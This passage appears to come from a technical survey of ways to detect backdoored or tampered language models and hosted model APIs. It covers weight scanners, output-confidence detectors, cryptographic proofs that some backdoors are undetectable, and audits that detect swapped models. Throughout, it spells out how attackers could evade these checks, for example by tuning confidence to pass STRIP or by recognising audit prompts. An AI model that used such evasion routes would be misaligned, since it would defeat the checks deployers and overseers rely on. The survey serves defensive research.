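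*Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-step method to measure how much a model's activations have to change before its answer does.

1. It finds the word that the model's last ten layers most often favour just before the answer begins.
2. It pushes the activations in those layers towards or away from that word, starting with a push of 1% of their size and increasing it in steps of 1% up to 50%.
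3. The smallest push that changes the answer's meaning is the causal robustness margin.

The method needs no labels, but it can take up to 100 extra runs per question, one for each size and direction.

Right answers had larger margins on average in all three models and on all five question sets. On trivia questions, Llama-3.1-8B had an average margin of 0.151 for right answers and 0.047 for wrong ones. But the margins overlapped, and the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B on trivia to 0.56 for Gemma-3-12B on medical exam questions, only slightly better than chance. Combining the margin with sampling agreement helped in every case, and raised Gemma's AUROC on trivia from 0.65 to 0.75. On the medical questions, however, combining the margin with the highest token probability made all three models' results slightly worse. A single answer with a large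 margin and low reported confidence would therefore be weak evidence of tampering.

The tampering might also shift these measurements. When a trigger flattens the probabilities, the favourite option stays only slightly ahead, so a very small push should be enough to change the answer. The margin would then also be small and seem to confirm the low confidence. CCPS may have the same weakness, because it acts on the final activations, which directly determine the output. A probe on earlier layers might do better if the backdoor takes effect only in later ones. Neither research group tested a tampered model, so all of this is conjecture. The question matters because a deployer with access to the activations usually controls the server too, and altered weights are then one of its main concerns.

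Ordinary training also shifts the margins. Komanduri and colleagues trained the models further on facts about selected subjects and compared them before and after. On questions about other subjects, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose only from 5.1% to 6.1%, but its average margin rose from 0.030 to 0.046. On 619 questions about the selected subjects that it got wrong both before and after the training, the average margin rose from 0.030 to 0.040. A deployer who compared margins before and after an update could easily mistake a harmless update for an attack.

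### Comparing with a second model

A second model provides a reference from outside the model that may have been tampered with, so it can help detect tampering that affects every question or a whole subject, which rewording the questions can't reveal. *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2026) lists such surrogate models as one of five ways to estimate a model's uncertainty and describes them as computationally efficient but limited in precision. In the medical service, the second model could rate how likely each of the first model's answers is to be right. Two models can also question each other about an answer over several turns, a method Joo and colleagues mention, but this takes more computation.

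When average confidence falls, the second model can help distinguish harder questions from tampering, because harder questions should lower its ratings too. If its ratings stay the same, the deployer has a good reason to pay for labels.

The same comparison also works for a single subject. Suppose the two models' scores normally differ from question to question with a standard deviation of 25 points. The average difference over 20 questions about one drug then has a standard error of about 6 points. If someone lowers the first model's confidence about that drug from 90% to 40%, the 50-point change is easy to detect. Tampering that depends on a rare trigger is harder to catch this way, because the two models often differ by 25 points on a single question even without tampering.

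The best reference is a trusted copy of the same model, because it should differ much less from the model being tested than other references would. A deployer that gets a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model from someone else can compare it with the original developer's published weights. Fine-tuning will have legitimately changed some confidence scores, but a large change on a subject it was not meant to affect would deserve an explanation.

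As with model judges, a different model from the same provider is riskier to compare against. Even a model from another company doesn't help when the tampering is in something both models read. If an attacker plants a document that casts doubt on one drug, both models may become less confident about it, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

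## Searching a model for a hidden trigger, and proofs that the search can fail

Rewording a question can expose a backdoor only after someone has sent the trigger. Security researchers have also built scanners that search a model for backdoors before it is deployed, and detectors that check each input or output while it runs. Almost all of these tools are designed to find backdoors that make the model write something the attacker wants. A backdoor that changes only the model's confidence leaves its answers unchanged, so tools that work against ordinary backdoors may miss it.

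### Scanning a model before use

Scanners for image classifiers can search for the trigger by looking for a small change that pushes many images into the same class. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) explains why this is hard to transfer to language models. An image search can adjust pixels in tiny steps, but a text search has to swap whole words, and the number of possible phrases is enormous. The search also has to exclude words that legitimately push a model towards an answer, such as "magnificent" in a review, which makes a positive rating more likely.

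BAIT, a scanner from 2025, searches for the attacker's target output rather than the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes the side effect of backdoors that BAIT relies on. A model that has learned to write a fixed sentence after the trigger also tends to finish that sentence without the trigger if given the first token. BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary in turn to a set of harmless prompts. After most tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt. If one token leads to the same high-probability continuation on every prompt, BAIT flags the model. In the tests described in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the threshold was a score of 0.9, and the models included three closed ones from OpenAI.

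*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) reports that BAIT's developers tested it on 153 language models with six kinds of attack and measured an AUROC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. But BAIT depends on a fixed target text, which a confidence-only backdoor doesn't have. *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports that BAIT classified a backdoored Llama-2-7B as clean, probably because that model's harmful answers varied with the request.

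Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger. It first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. It then tests suspicious phrases from those fragments for two effects. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attract attention (the mechanism that determines which parts of the input affect the next token) almost independently of the rest of the prompt. The trigger also sharply lowers the output's entropy, meaning the output becomes far more predictable. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, since part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

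Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner with a false alarm rate of 20% would still raise no false alarms about one time in 18. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

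The leaked training data may also reveal little if the trigger is a topic rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. The model generated 512 texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. In the medical service, a backdoor tied to one drug might be just as hard to find this way.

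Other scanners read the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary and puts one of the trigger's tokens first. It needs no examples and no knowledge of what the backdoor does. But an attacker who knew which part of the weights the method reads could keep the trigger out of that part, and the method then recovered the trigger in none of 16 models. In the eight of those models where random noise filled the gap, the attack still worked every time.

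Hasan and Hossain tested a method for deployers who can't see the weights. It feeds each answer back to the model as the next question, so that the conversation drifts towards the material the model was trained on. They planted backdoors in six open models with 3 to 15 billion weights and started conversations from 20 ordinary prompts, such as a request for a coffee recipe. The method exposed the backdoor in five of the six models, although only 19.2% of the starting prompts led to it. Repeating the same prompt instead exposed it in one of 120 cases. The tester has to recognise the backdoor from the model's answers, and all the planted backdoors made the models write openly malicious text. If the conversation reached a trigger that changed only confidence, the tester would see an ordinary answer.

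### Checking each input and output

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that monitors the model's confidence as it writes. Suppose an attacker puts the same target sentence into 10% of 10,000 training examples, and the model trains on them three times. It sees the target 3,000 times and each clean example three times, so it memorizes the target. It then writes every token of the sentence with near certainty, whereas ordinary text has points where several continuations are plausible. ConfGuard raises an alarm when more than ten consecutive tokens each have a probability above 99%.

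The table gives the share of backdoored outputs it caught, followed by its false alarm rate on clean inputs. Each figure is an average over five kinds of trigger, and the target text was a command that downloads a malicious program.

| Model | Questions about social situations | General chat | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4%, 1.7% | 99.3%, 5.3% | 97.0%, 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7%, 1.4% | 98.8%, 6.0% | 94.1%, 18.6% |
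| DeepSeek-7B | 99.8%, 9.4% | 99.7%, 3.8% | 97.7%, 8.7% |

The detection rates are high, but the false alarms would be a burden where triggers are rare. If ten of 10,000 questions contained the trigger, ConfGuard would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 140 to 1,860 ordinary answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen was trained on the common-sense questions and therefore assigned unusually high probabilities to its answers. The other two target texts they tried were also fixed. *BackFlush* (2026) objects that ConfGuard becomes impractical when one trigger leads to several outputs. The method also needs token probabilities, which some services no longer return.

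ConfGuard's best-known predecessor is STRIP, which Gao and colleagues designed for image classifiers in 2019. STRIP makes several copies of an input and mixes each with other, harmless material. The added material makes the predictions for an ordinary input varied or uncertain, but if the input contains the trigger, the classifier keeps giving the attacker's answer with high certainty. STRIP therefore flags an input when the predictions across its copies have low entropy.

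*MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested STRIP on the small language model Gemma-3-4B, with a backdoor that responds to the length of the input instead of its wording. Inputs of at least 90 tokens activate it, and STRIP's added text lengthens every input by about 60 tokens. The table shows the entropy of the first token, averaged over 50 inputs with 15 copies each.

| Length before mixing | Clean model | Backdoored model |
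|---|---|---|
| 25–34 tokens | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 45–54 tokens | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 65–70 tokens | 0.79 | 0.01 |

STRIP detected the backdoor in longer inputs only because the text it added had activated it. BAIT found nothing, and the ONION word filter left the attack working on at least 90.5% of inputs because there was no unusual word to remove. *MetaBackdoor* adds that a deployer who suspected such a trigger could test for it by asking similar questions at different lengths. Many triggers are easy to test for once someone has thought of the right feature.

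Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Falsehoods*, used uncertainty to detect a different attack, in which someone between the user and the model adds text to the user's question. The added text was an instruction to answer wrongly, a false statement about the subject, or an unrelated fact. They tested seven language models, including GPT-4o, on questions that each model had answered correctly without the added text. For each model, they trained classifiers to recognise an attack from the answer's entropy, perplexity and average token probability.

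Classifiers trained for one attack had average AUROCs of 0.95 for the instruction, 0.87 for the false statement and 0.89 for the unrelated fact. A single classifier for all three reached only 0.59, close to chance, because the attacks affect uncertainty differently. In Llama-3-8B, the instruction raised average entropy on trivia questions from 0.10 to 0.45, and the unrelated fact raised it to 0.25. In Phi-3.5-mini, the false statement lowered entropy on all three question sets, making the model more certain. A deployer doesn't know which attack to expect, so 0.59 is the more realistic figure. Fastowski and colleagues acknowledge that even the higher figures may partly reflect how well the classifiers detect wrong answers, because all the unattacked answers in the comparison were right.

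### Backdoors that change only confidence

Researchers seem to have tried only one detector, the ONION filter, on a confidence-only backdoor, and it barely weakened the one that Zeng and colleagues built. The table's entries for the other tools are predictions based on how each tool works, not experimental results.

| Tool | What it looks for | If the trigger flattens confidence | If the trigger raises confidence |
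|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | The same continuation after many prompts | No fixed text to find | No fixed text to find |
| Microsoft's scanner | Leaked training data, unusual attention, a fall in entropy | Entropy rises, but the other two signs may remain | Entropy falls, perhaps only slightly |
| Khilar's statistic | The trigger's tokens in the weights | May work | May work |
| Feeding answers back | Malicious text | Answers look ordinary | Answers look ordinary |
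| ConfGuard | More than ten near-certain tokens in a row | Fewer such runs than usual | More runs in long answers, none in one-letter answers |
| STRIP | Low entropy that survives mixing | Entropy rises, so the input passes | Entropy falls, so the input may raise an alarm |

Tools that search for the trigger itself are the most promising, because they depend least on what the trigger does. A related approach is to train a classifier on the weights of models known to be clean or backdoored. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) reports that one such classifier did well on several benchmarks. Researchers could extend this approach to tampered uncertainty by training the classifier on models whose confidence they had altered themselves.

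An attacker who controls the model's uncertainty can also evade detectors that rely on it. Suppose a backdoor makes the medical service choose a wrong dose from six options. If the model gives that option 99% probability and splits the rest equally, the entropy is 0.07 and STRIP flags the input. If it gives the wrong option 30% and each of the others 14%, the entropy is 1.74, close to the maximum of 1.79, and STRIP passes the input. The service would still choose the wrong dose, because it is the most probable option, but it would hold the low-confidence answer for a clinician. The two checks therefore work better together, because an attacker who needs high confidence to get past the clinician can't evade STRIP this way.

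The classifiers that Fastowski and colleagues trained have the same problem, because they learned what uncertainty looks like in an untampered model under attack. If someone later altered the weights so that the model stayed confident when given misleading text, the three numbers would look normal. The attacker could also lower the model's confidence on ordinary questions, causing false alarms until the deployer switched the detector off. Fastowski and colleagues expect that attackers could learn to avoid spikes in uncertainty, and recommend adding other signals.

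### A trigger that works like a digital signature

Immature tools might explain these failures, but better tools may not find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors will defeat any practical test if certain standard assumptions of cryptography hold. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to build a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it change a few insignificant digits in any application so that the classifier approves it. It could then sell this service to applicants, and no practical test would reveal the backdoor to the bank.

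The construction uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update comes from them. The signer uses a secret key to produce a matching signature for any message. Anyone else can check the signature with a public key but can't produce one with it. In the backdoored classifier, a checking procedure runs alongside the normal calculation and treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the procedure sets the output. Otherwise, the classifier behaves exactly as it did before.

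An ordinary input almost certainly does not contain a valid signature. Suppose a random guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being valid, a common level of security. A tester who tried a billion inputs a second for the age of the universe would have roughly one chance in a trillion of finding the backdoor. Because the signature is secure, no practical method does much better than guessing.

This result assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The backdoor works for any classifier, and a tester who can only submit inputs and see the outputs (the "black-box" case) can't detect it. Someone who reads the weights might notice the checking procedure but still couldn't find an input that activates the backdoor. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

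The second result covers testers who can read everything, including the weights and the training data (the "white-box" case), but it applies only to certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker trains the network honestly on the agreed data but draws those numbers from a specially prepared source. Telling them apart from ordinary random numbers would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. For one type of network, these are the lattice problems that underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. This backdoor is easier to copy, because anyone who sees a single input before and after it is altered to trigger the backdoor can work out the key.

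In both results, "undetectable" means that no test that runs in a reasonable time can tell the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing. The proofs apply to a tester who doesn't have the key and examines the model before anyone uses the backdoor. They don't show that a triggered input will go unnoticed.

### What the theorem means for calibration checks

A calibration check on a reference set only queries the model and computes statistics from its answers, so the black-box result covers it. Goldwasser and colleagues considered classifiers that return one of two labels, and their backdoor changes the label. But the backdoor's checking procedure can set the output to anything, so it could also change 90% confidence to 17% without changing the label. On every question the auditor could find, the confidence would be the same as the clean model's, so the ECE, the Brier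 score and every other measure would also match, however many answers the auditor labelled.

Collecting more examples could fill the gaps in the audit experiment's reference set, but it can't help detect this kind of backdoor, so a good result on ordinary questions can't rule one out. That result is still evidence against tampering that affects ordinary questions, such as an altered standing instruction or a drop in confidence about one drug. The theorem doesn't show how common these backdoors are.

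In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended the white-box result to neural networks in general, provided that the provider scrambles the finished network with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that makes a program unreadable without changing what it does. A company could justify this as protecting trade secrets. For language models, the attack also needs a way to hide the key in natural-sounding text, since words have no insignificant digits to alter. The result is theoretical, and the paper leaves open how to build such a backdoor in practice. The proof does not cover ordinary open-weight models, which are not scrambled in this way.

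### Attackers may settle for less

An attacker may not need cryptography if simpler backdoors already pass the usual checks. Many attackers couldn't use it, because someone who can only add poisoned examples to the training data can't add a signature check to the network. Goldwasser and colleagues also expect such poisoning to leave detectable traces. The backdoors in Microsoft's tests often responded to fragments of the trigger, which gives a scanner many chances to find them, whereas a signature check rejects anything but a valid signature.

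Goldwasser and colleagues, however, consider the signature backdoor simple enough to be practical. They show that a network of four layers, far fewer than a modern language model has, can carry out the check for some signature schemes. A provider that serves the model from its own machines could even run the check in the serving software instead of hiding it in the weights. The theorem is therefore more relevant than it first seems to a deployer that buys access to a closed model.

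### Catching the trigger when someone uses it

A backdoor does harm only when a triggered input arrives, and the deployer can examine that input. A widely used type of signature is 64 bytes long, or 86 apparently random characters when written as text. A person would notice that string at the end of a question about medicines, and a filter might too, so Kalavasis and colleagues need a way to hide the key in ordinary language. The rewording test might also stop the trigger, because rewording would usually make the signature invalid, but a signature with error correction can survive small changes.

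Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when a defender can be sure of catching a trigger in use. In their game, the attacker picks a function that labels inputs 0 or 1, and one input is then chosen at random as the trigger. The attacker alters the function so that it mislabels the trigger and at most a small share *ε* of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. The trigger is random because an attacker who could choose it freely could make the original and altered functions mirror images of each other, and the defender could then do no better than guess.

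With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*. Here *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of this type can label in every possible way. The defender labels a small random sample of inputs with the suspect function, then uses those labels to predict the label of the input in question. The defender repeats this with fresh samples. A small sample rarely contains an altered input, so most of the predictions reflect the original function. If most predictions differ from the label the suspect function gave, the defender flags the input.

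The medical service could try something similar by training a small model to predict the main model's confidence from its other answers, but the guarantee would mean little. The VC dimension of a large neural network is at least comparable to its number of weights, so the guarantee would cover a model with billions of weights only if the trigger affected far less than one input in a billion. Limited computing power restricts the defence further. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable type of function. They also prove, under assumptions similar to those of Kalavasis and colleagues, that no efficient defence works for all programs of reasonable size.

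Researchers have also detected backdoors in use by reading a model's activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that detected when a deliberately backdoored language model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99, without access to the trigger. It warns that a backdoor trained to evade a known probe may not leave the same sign. Such a probe may also fail to register a drop in confidence as misbehaviour.

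### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People wash their hands without first checking for germs, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, apply the same idea to backdoors. Their starting point is an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but gives wrong results for a random 15% of inputs, and 37 + 52 may be one of them. Instead of asking for that sum, the user picks a random number, say 68, and asks for three others:

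1. 37 + 68 = 105, which gives 05.
2. 52 − 68 = −16, which gives 84.
3. 05 + 84 = 89, which is the answer to 37 + 52.

The program never receives the original question, so a backdoor that responds only to 37 + 52 would have no effect. All three steps are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so if the user repeats the procedure with many random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly correct.

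The 2024 paper proves that this approach works when the correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns, such as being close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs. This condition depends on the task, not the model, so a dishonest provider can't break it. But questions about medicines have no known pattern of this kind. Rewording a question is only loosely similar to this method, because the new version stays close to the original and an attacker could have tampered with all the nearby versions too.

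Smoothing with random noise is limited for the same reason. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can neutralise a backdoor if the trigger changes the input by less than the noise does, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change. Further training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a provider can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same outputs but ordinary training no longer changes it. Zeng and colleagues' backdoor survived retraining even though the network had not been rebuilt in this way.

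The deployer could instead require a cryptographic proof that the provider trained the model as agreed. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because the attacker in the white-box result tampers only with those and otherwise follows the training procedure exactly. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the deployer could supply the random numbers, or that several independent servers could generate them together. This works when the provider only supplies computing power to run a procedure the deployer specified. It is much harder when the deployer also relies on the provider to decide how to train the model, as most deployers of language models do.

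## What tests of live model services have found

A deployer that rents a model from a provider can't scan its weights, but it can test whether the service's behaviour has changed. These tests don't measure calibration, but like the other checks without labels, they can show when labelled answers are worth paying for. In the cheapest test, described in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent a service the one-letter prompt "x", asked for a single token of output and recorded the returned logprobs.

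### Averaging the token probabilities of one short prompt

A service that supports logprobs usually returns them for its 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The values vary slightly between identical requests. A server processes many requests together, which affects the rounding, and the next request may go to a different machine. The test therefore compares averages. For each token *i*, it averages the logprob over *N* requests on one date and over *N* requests on another. If a reply leaves the token out, the test uses the lowest logprob in that reply, because the true value can't be higher. The test statistic is the average difference over all *n* tokens that appeared:

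$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\bar{a}_i^{(1)}-\bar{a}_i^{(2)}\bigr|$$

Suppose only two tokens appear. One averages −0.50 on the first date and −0.80 on the second, and the other averages −1.20 and −1.10. Then *S* = (0.30 + 0.10)/2 = 0.20.

A permutation test shows whether chance could explain a value that large. It pools the 2*N* replies, shuffles them into two new groups of *N*, recalculates *S* and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which *S* is at least as large as the original value.

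To measure how small a change the test can detect, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They deleted some weights, added random noise to the weights, or trained the model further on 1 to 512 ordinary conversations. The further training either changed all the weights or used LoRA, which needs less computation because it trains only a small addition to them. The table compares logprob tracking with two other methods. AUC is the same measure as AUROC, and here it measures how well each method tells altered models from unaltered ones.

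| Test | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing (comparing sampled text) | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The costs assume that the tester sends each prompt once an hour at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each comparison used ten replies per prompt from each version, so a tester working at that rate would need about ten hours to collect the second group. The confidence intervals of the first two tests overlap, so the clearest advantage of logprob tracking over the algebra questions is its price. It also detected smaller changes, reaching an AUC of 0.9 with about one weight in 1,000 deleted, compared with one in 16 for the algebra questions and half the weights for model equality testing.

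### Four months of monitoring

Chauvin and colleagues then sent the same prompt every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints from ten providers, where an endpoint is one model as one provider serves it. An hourly permutation test at a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year on each endpoint, so they used a stricter rule. It compared the latest 24 replies with the previous 24 and raised an alarm only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

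The test flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because the weights are public. It flagged none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, so a deployer using one endpoint could realistically have people label a few hundred answers after every alarm.

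Nobody confirmed what had caused the changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. In one case the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

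The strict rule was also much less sensitive than the test had been in the laboratory. Logprobs are natural logarithms, so an *S* of 1.0 means a typical token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. The rule would have missed tampering that shifted the reply to "x" by less than that.

### Whether a backdoor would show without its trigger

A change test, unlike a calibration check on ordinary questions, may detect a backdoor without its trigger, because the training that plants the backdoor also alters weights the model uses for other prompts. In the benchmark, training on ordinary conversations changed the model's reply to a one-letter prompt. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, trained all the weights of Llama-3-8B on computer code and then had it continue passages from Wikipedia. After one pass through the code, their test detected the change more than half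 the time.

Extending this to tampered uncertainty is an inference, because none of these experiments used a backdoor that changes only confidence. The main doubt concerns LoRA, which Zeng and colleagues used to plant their backdoor and which was the hardest kind of change for logprob tracking to detect. In a small Qwen model, 256 steps of LoRA training moved the weights only about as far as one step of ordinary training.

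Those LoRA runs, however, used a very low learning rate. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained two models with LoRA on 500 examples at a learning rate 100 times higher, and began to detect the change within the first pass through the data. These runs may be closer to a real attack, because an attacker has to train a model hard enough for the backdoor to work reliably. But the researchers compared longer pieces of text from many prompts, so their results give little evidence about whether "x" alone would have been enough.

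An attacker who expects such tests could also train the model to keep its old probabilities on ordinary prompts. The cryptographic backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described can leave the output unchanged for every practical test prompt, so a change test would not detect them.

Other kinds of tampering are easier to detect this way, such as a server rescaling every logprob it reports, which raises *S* directly. But a bare "x" sent to the provider won't reveal edits to the medical service's own standing instructions, because that request doesn't include them. The deployer should send the test prompt with its usual instructions attached.

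### Tests that need only text

Most services don't return the probabilities that this method needs. When Chauvin and colleagues tested the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, only 164 (23%) of the 710 that responded returned logprobs. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists what 11 providers offered in March 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned up to 20 logprobs per token and Google's Vertex AI returned five, while Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Mistral and Nebius returned none. OpenAI and Google have since withdrawn logprobs from some of their newest models.

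#### Prompts on which two tokens are tied

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a cheap alternative for services that return only text. It looks for prompts on which the model's two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. If their raw scores differ by *d* and the temperature is *T*, the model chooses the first one with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

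when no other token is close. Suppose an update changes *d* from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need about 250,000 samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001 it rises to 99.995%, so a model that used to alternate between the two tokens now almost always gives the same one.

The tester finds such prompts by sending many random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce different replies. To monitor the model, the tester then sends five of these prompts three times each. If the model hasn't changed and the top two tokens are exactly tied for each prompt, one prompt gives three identical replies a quarter of the time, but all five do so only about once in 1,000 tries.

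This test reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. At the same cost, the best earlier text-only test reached 0.61. In a search of 131 live endpoints, 78% had at least one suitable prompt. The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They could confirm one, because the provider Together AI had announced that requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model would go to a different, 14-billion-weight model.

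The deployer must be able to set the temperature, which rules out GPT-6 Astra. Hidden reasoning is also an obstacle because the tester can't see the first token the model writes.

#### Comparing whole answers with a trusted copy

Model equality testing, which Gao and colleagues introduced, compares two sets of sampled text. The reference set can come from the published weights or from the same service at an earlier date. The auditor collects about ten completions for each of 25 prompts and counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. If two completions from the same source match at 20 positions on average and two from different sources match at 17, the distance between the sources is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. A permutation test shows whether a distance that large would be likely by chance.

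With completions of up to 50 tokens, the test had a median power of 77.4% against watermarking and quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save money). In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models. Some endpoints differed from Meta's weights more than a different language model would have.

The rank-based uniformity test by Zhu and colleagues requires the auditor to run the open-weight model locally. The auditor sends the service 100 ordinary user questions, once each, and has the local copy answer each one 100 times. For each question, the test ranks the service's answer among the local ones by how unusual its tokens are. If the two models are the same, the ranks spread evenly, as they do in PITMonitor.

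The test was especially good at detecting hidden standing instructions. Zhu and colleagues added instructions designed to make a model ignore its safety rules and varied the share of requests that included them from none to all. The test's average power was between 86% and 90%. An attacker could use the same access to alter how a model states its confidence, though a subtler instruction might change the text less.

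An ordinary formatting difference can make a service appear to be running a different model. Model equality testing flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, and once Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the model in only 21% of trials.

#### Swapping the model on some requests

A dishonest provider can use a cheaper model for only some requests. Two papers from October 2026 address this. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the claimed model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer from the service is. It adjusts for a shift that affects all the answers, since honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, then counts the answers that are still very surprising. It sets the alarm threshold by running the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

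The test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When the provider swapped the model on 10% of requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting the swap from 200 requests in 13 of 16 test settings. The previous release of the same model was harder to detect when answers were short, with a 33% or 42% chance of detection depending on the provider. In one setting with longer answers, the test almost never detected that release, even when it served 25% of requests. Model equality testing and the rank-based test had no power to detect a 10% swap in the main comparisons when they had to tolerate the same range of honest settings.

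*API-TAIL* is designed to treat a change in temperature as legitimate, even if a server secretly lowers the temperature to inflate sampling agreement. A deployer that uses it to look for tampered uncertainty should therefore also check whether the temperature it estimates matches the one requested.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that doesn't need the model's weights, only a trusted endpoint for the same model, such as the original developer's. The test repeatedly asks for a choice from a short list of numbers, letters or colours and compares how often each option comes up. This works because models pick some options much more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The test uses five prompts with 50 replies each, and costs between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models priced in the paper. For those models,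 it was right more than 99.5% of the time when distinguishing an honest service from one that had swapped the model entirely. It also estimated what share of requests a provider had sent to a different model, but only in simulations.

The test also detected some changes to the instructions. When the service still ran DeepSeek's model but told it to answer directly or in a certain format, at most 1% of audits passed. With some changed instructions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or the DeepSeek model passed every audit, so a pass doesn't prove that the instructions are unchanged.

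*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) compared 165 models using similar questions in four languages. With the threshold set so that both kinds of error were equally common, the test rejected 7.3% of true claims about which model was answering and accepted 7.3% of false ones. In 10 of 34 comparisons between two providers serving the same model, the answers differed about as much as those of two different models. Bruckner notes that updated weights, caching or openly permitted quantization could explain such differences.

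The table summarises what the auditor needs for each test.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Requests per check |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Token probabilities and an earlier record | 10 |
| Tied tokens | Control of the temperature and an earlier record | 15 |
| Model equality testing | The published weights or an earlier record | About 250 |
| Rank-based uniformity | A local copy of the model | 100 |
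| *API-TAIL* | A local copy of the model | 200 |
| Choices from a list | A trusted endpoint for the same model | 250 |

The main weakness of all these tests is that they need a clean reference. As with PITMonitor, an earlier record can't reveal tampering that began before the record was made, and a trusted copy doesn't help if it contains the same backdoor.

### Providers that recognise the test

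A provider can also pass these tests by treating the test requests differently. Cai and colleagues describe a server that detects known prompts, sends them to the genuine model and uses a cheaper one for everything else. A tampered service could similarly return genuine confidence scores for known test prompts and altered scores for everything else. An hourly request containing only "x" would be easy to recognise. Chauvin and colleagues found that longer prompts worked at least as well, so a deployer could rotate through many ordinary-looking ones. The deployer would need a baseline for each prompt.

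Cai and colleagues also tested random swapping. When a quantized model answered 20% of requests, model equality testing detected the swapping only about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate. The rank-based test uses ordinary questions that are hard to pick out from other requests, but Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a provider that knew the method. Bruckner suggests rewording the questions for each audit but leaves testing this to future work.

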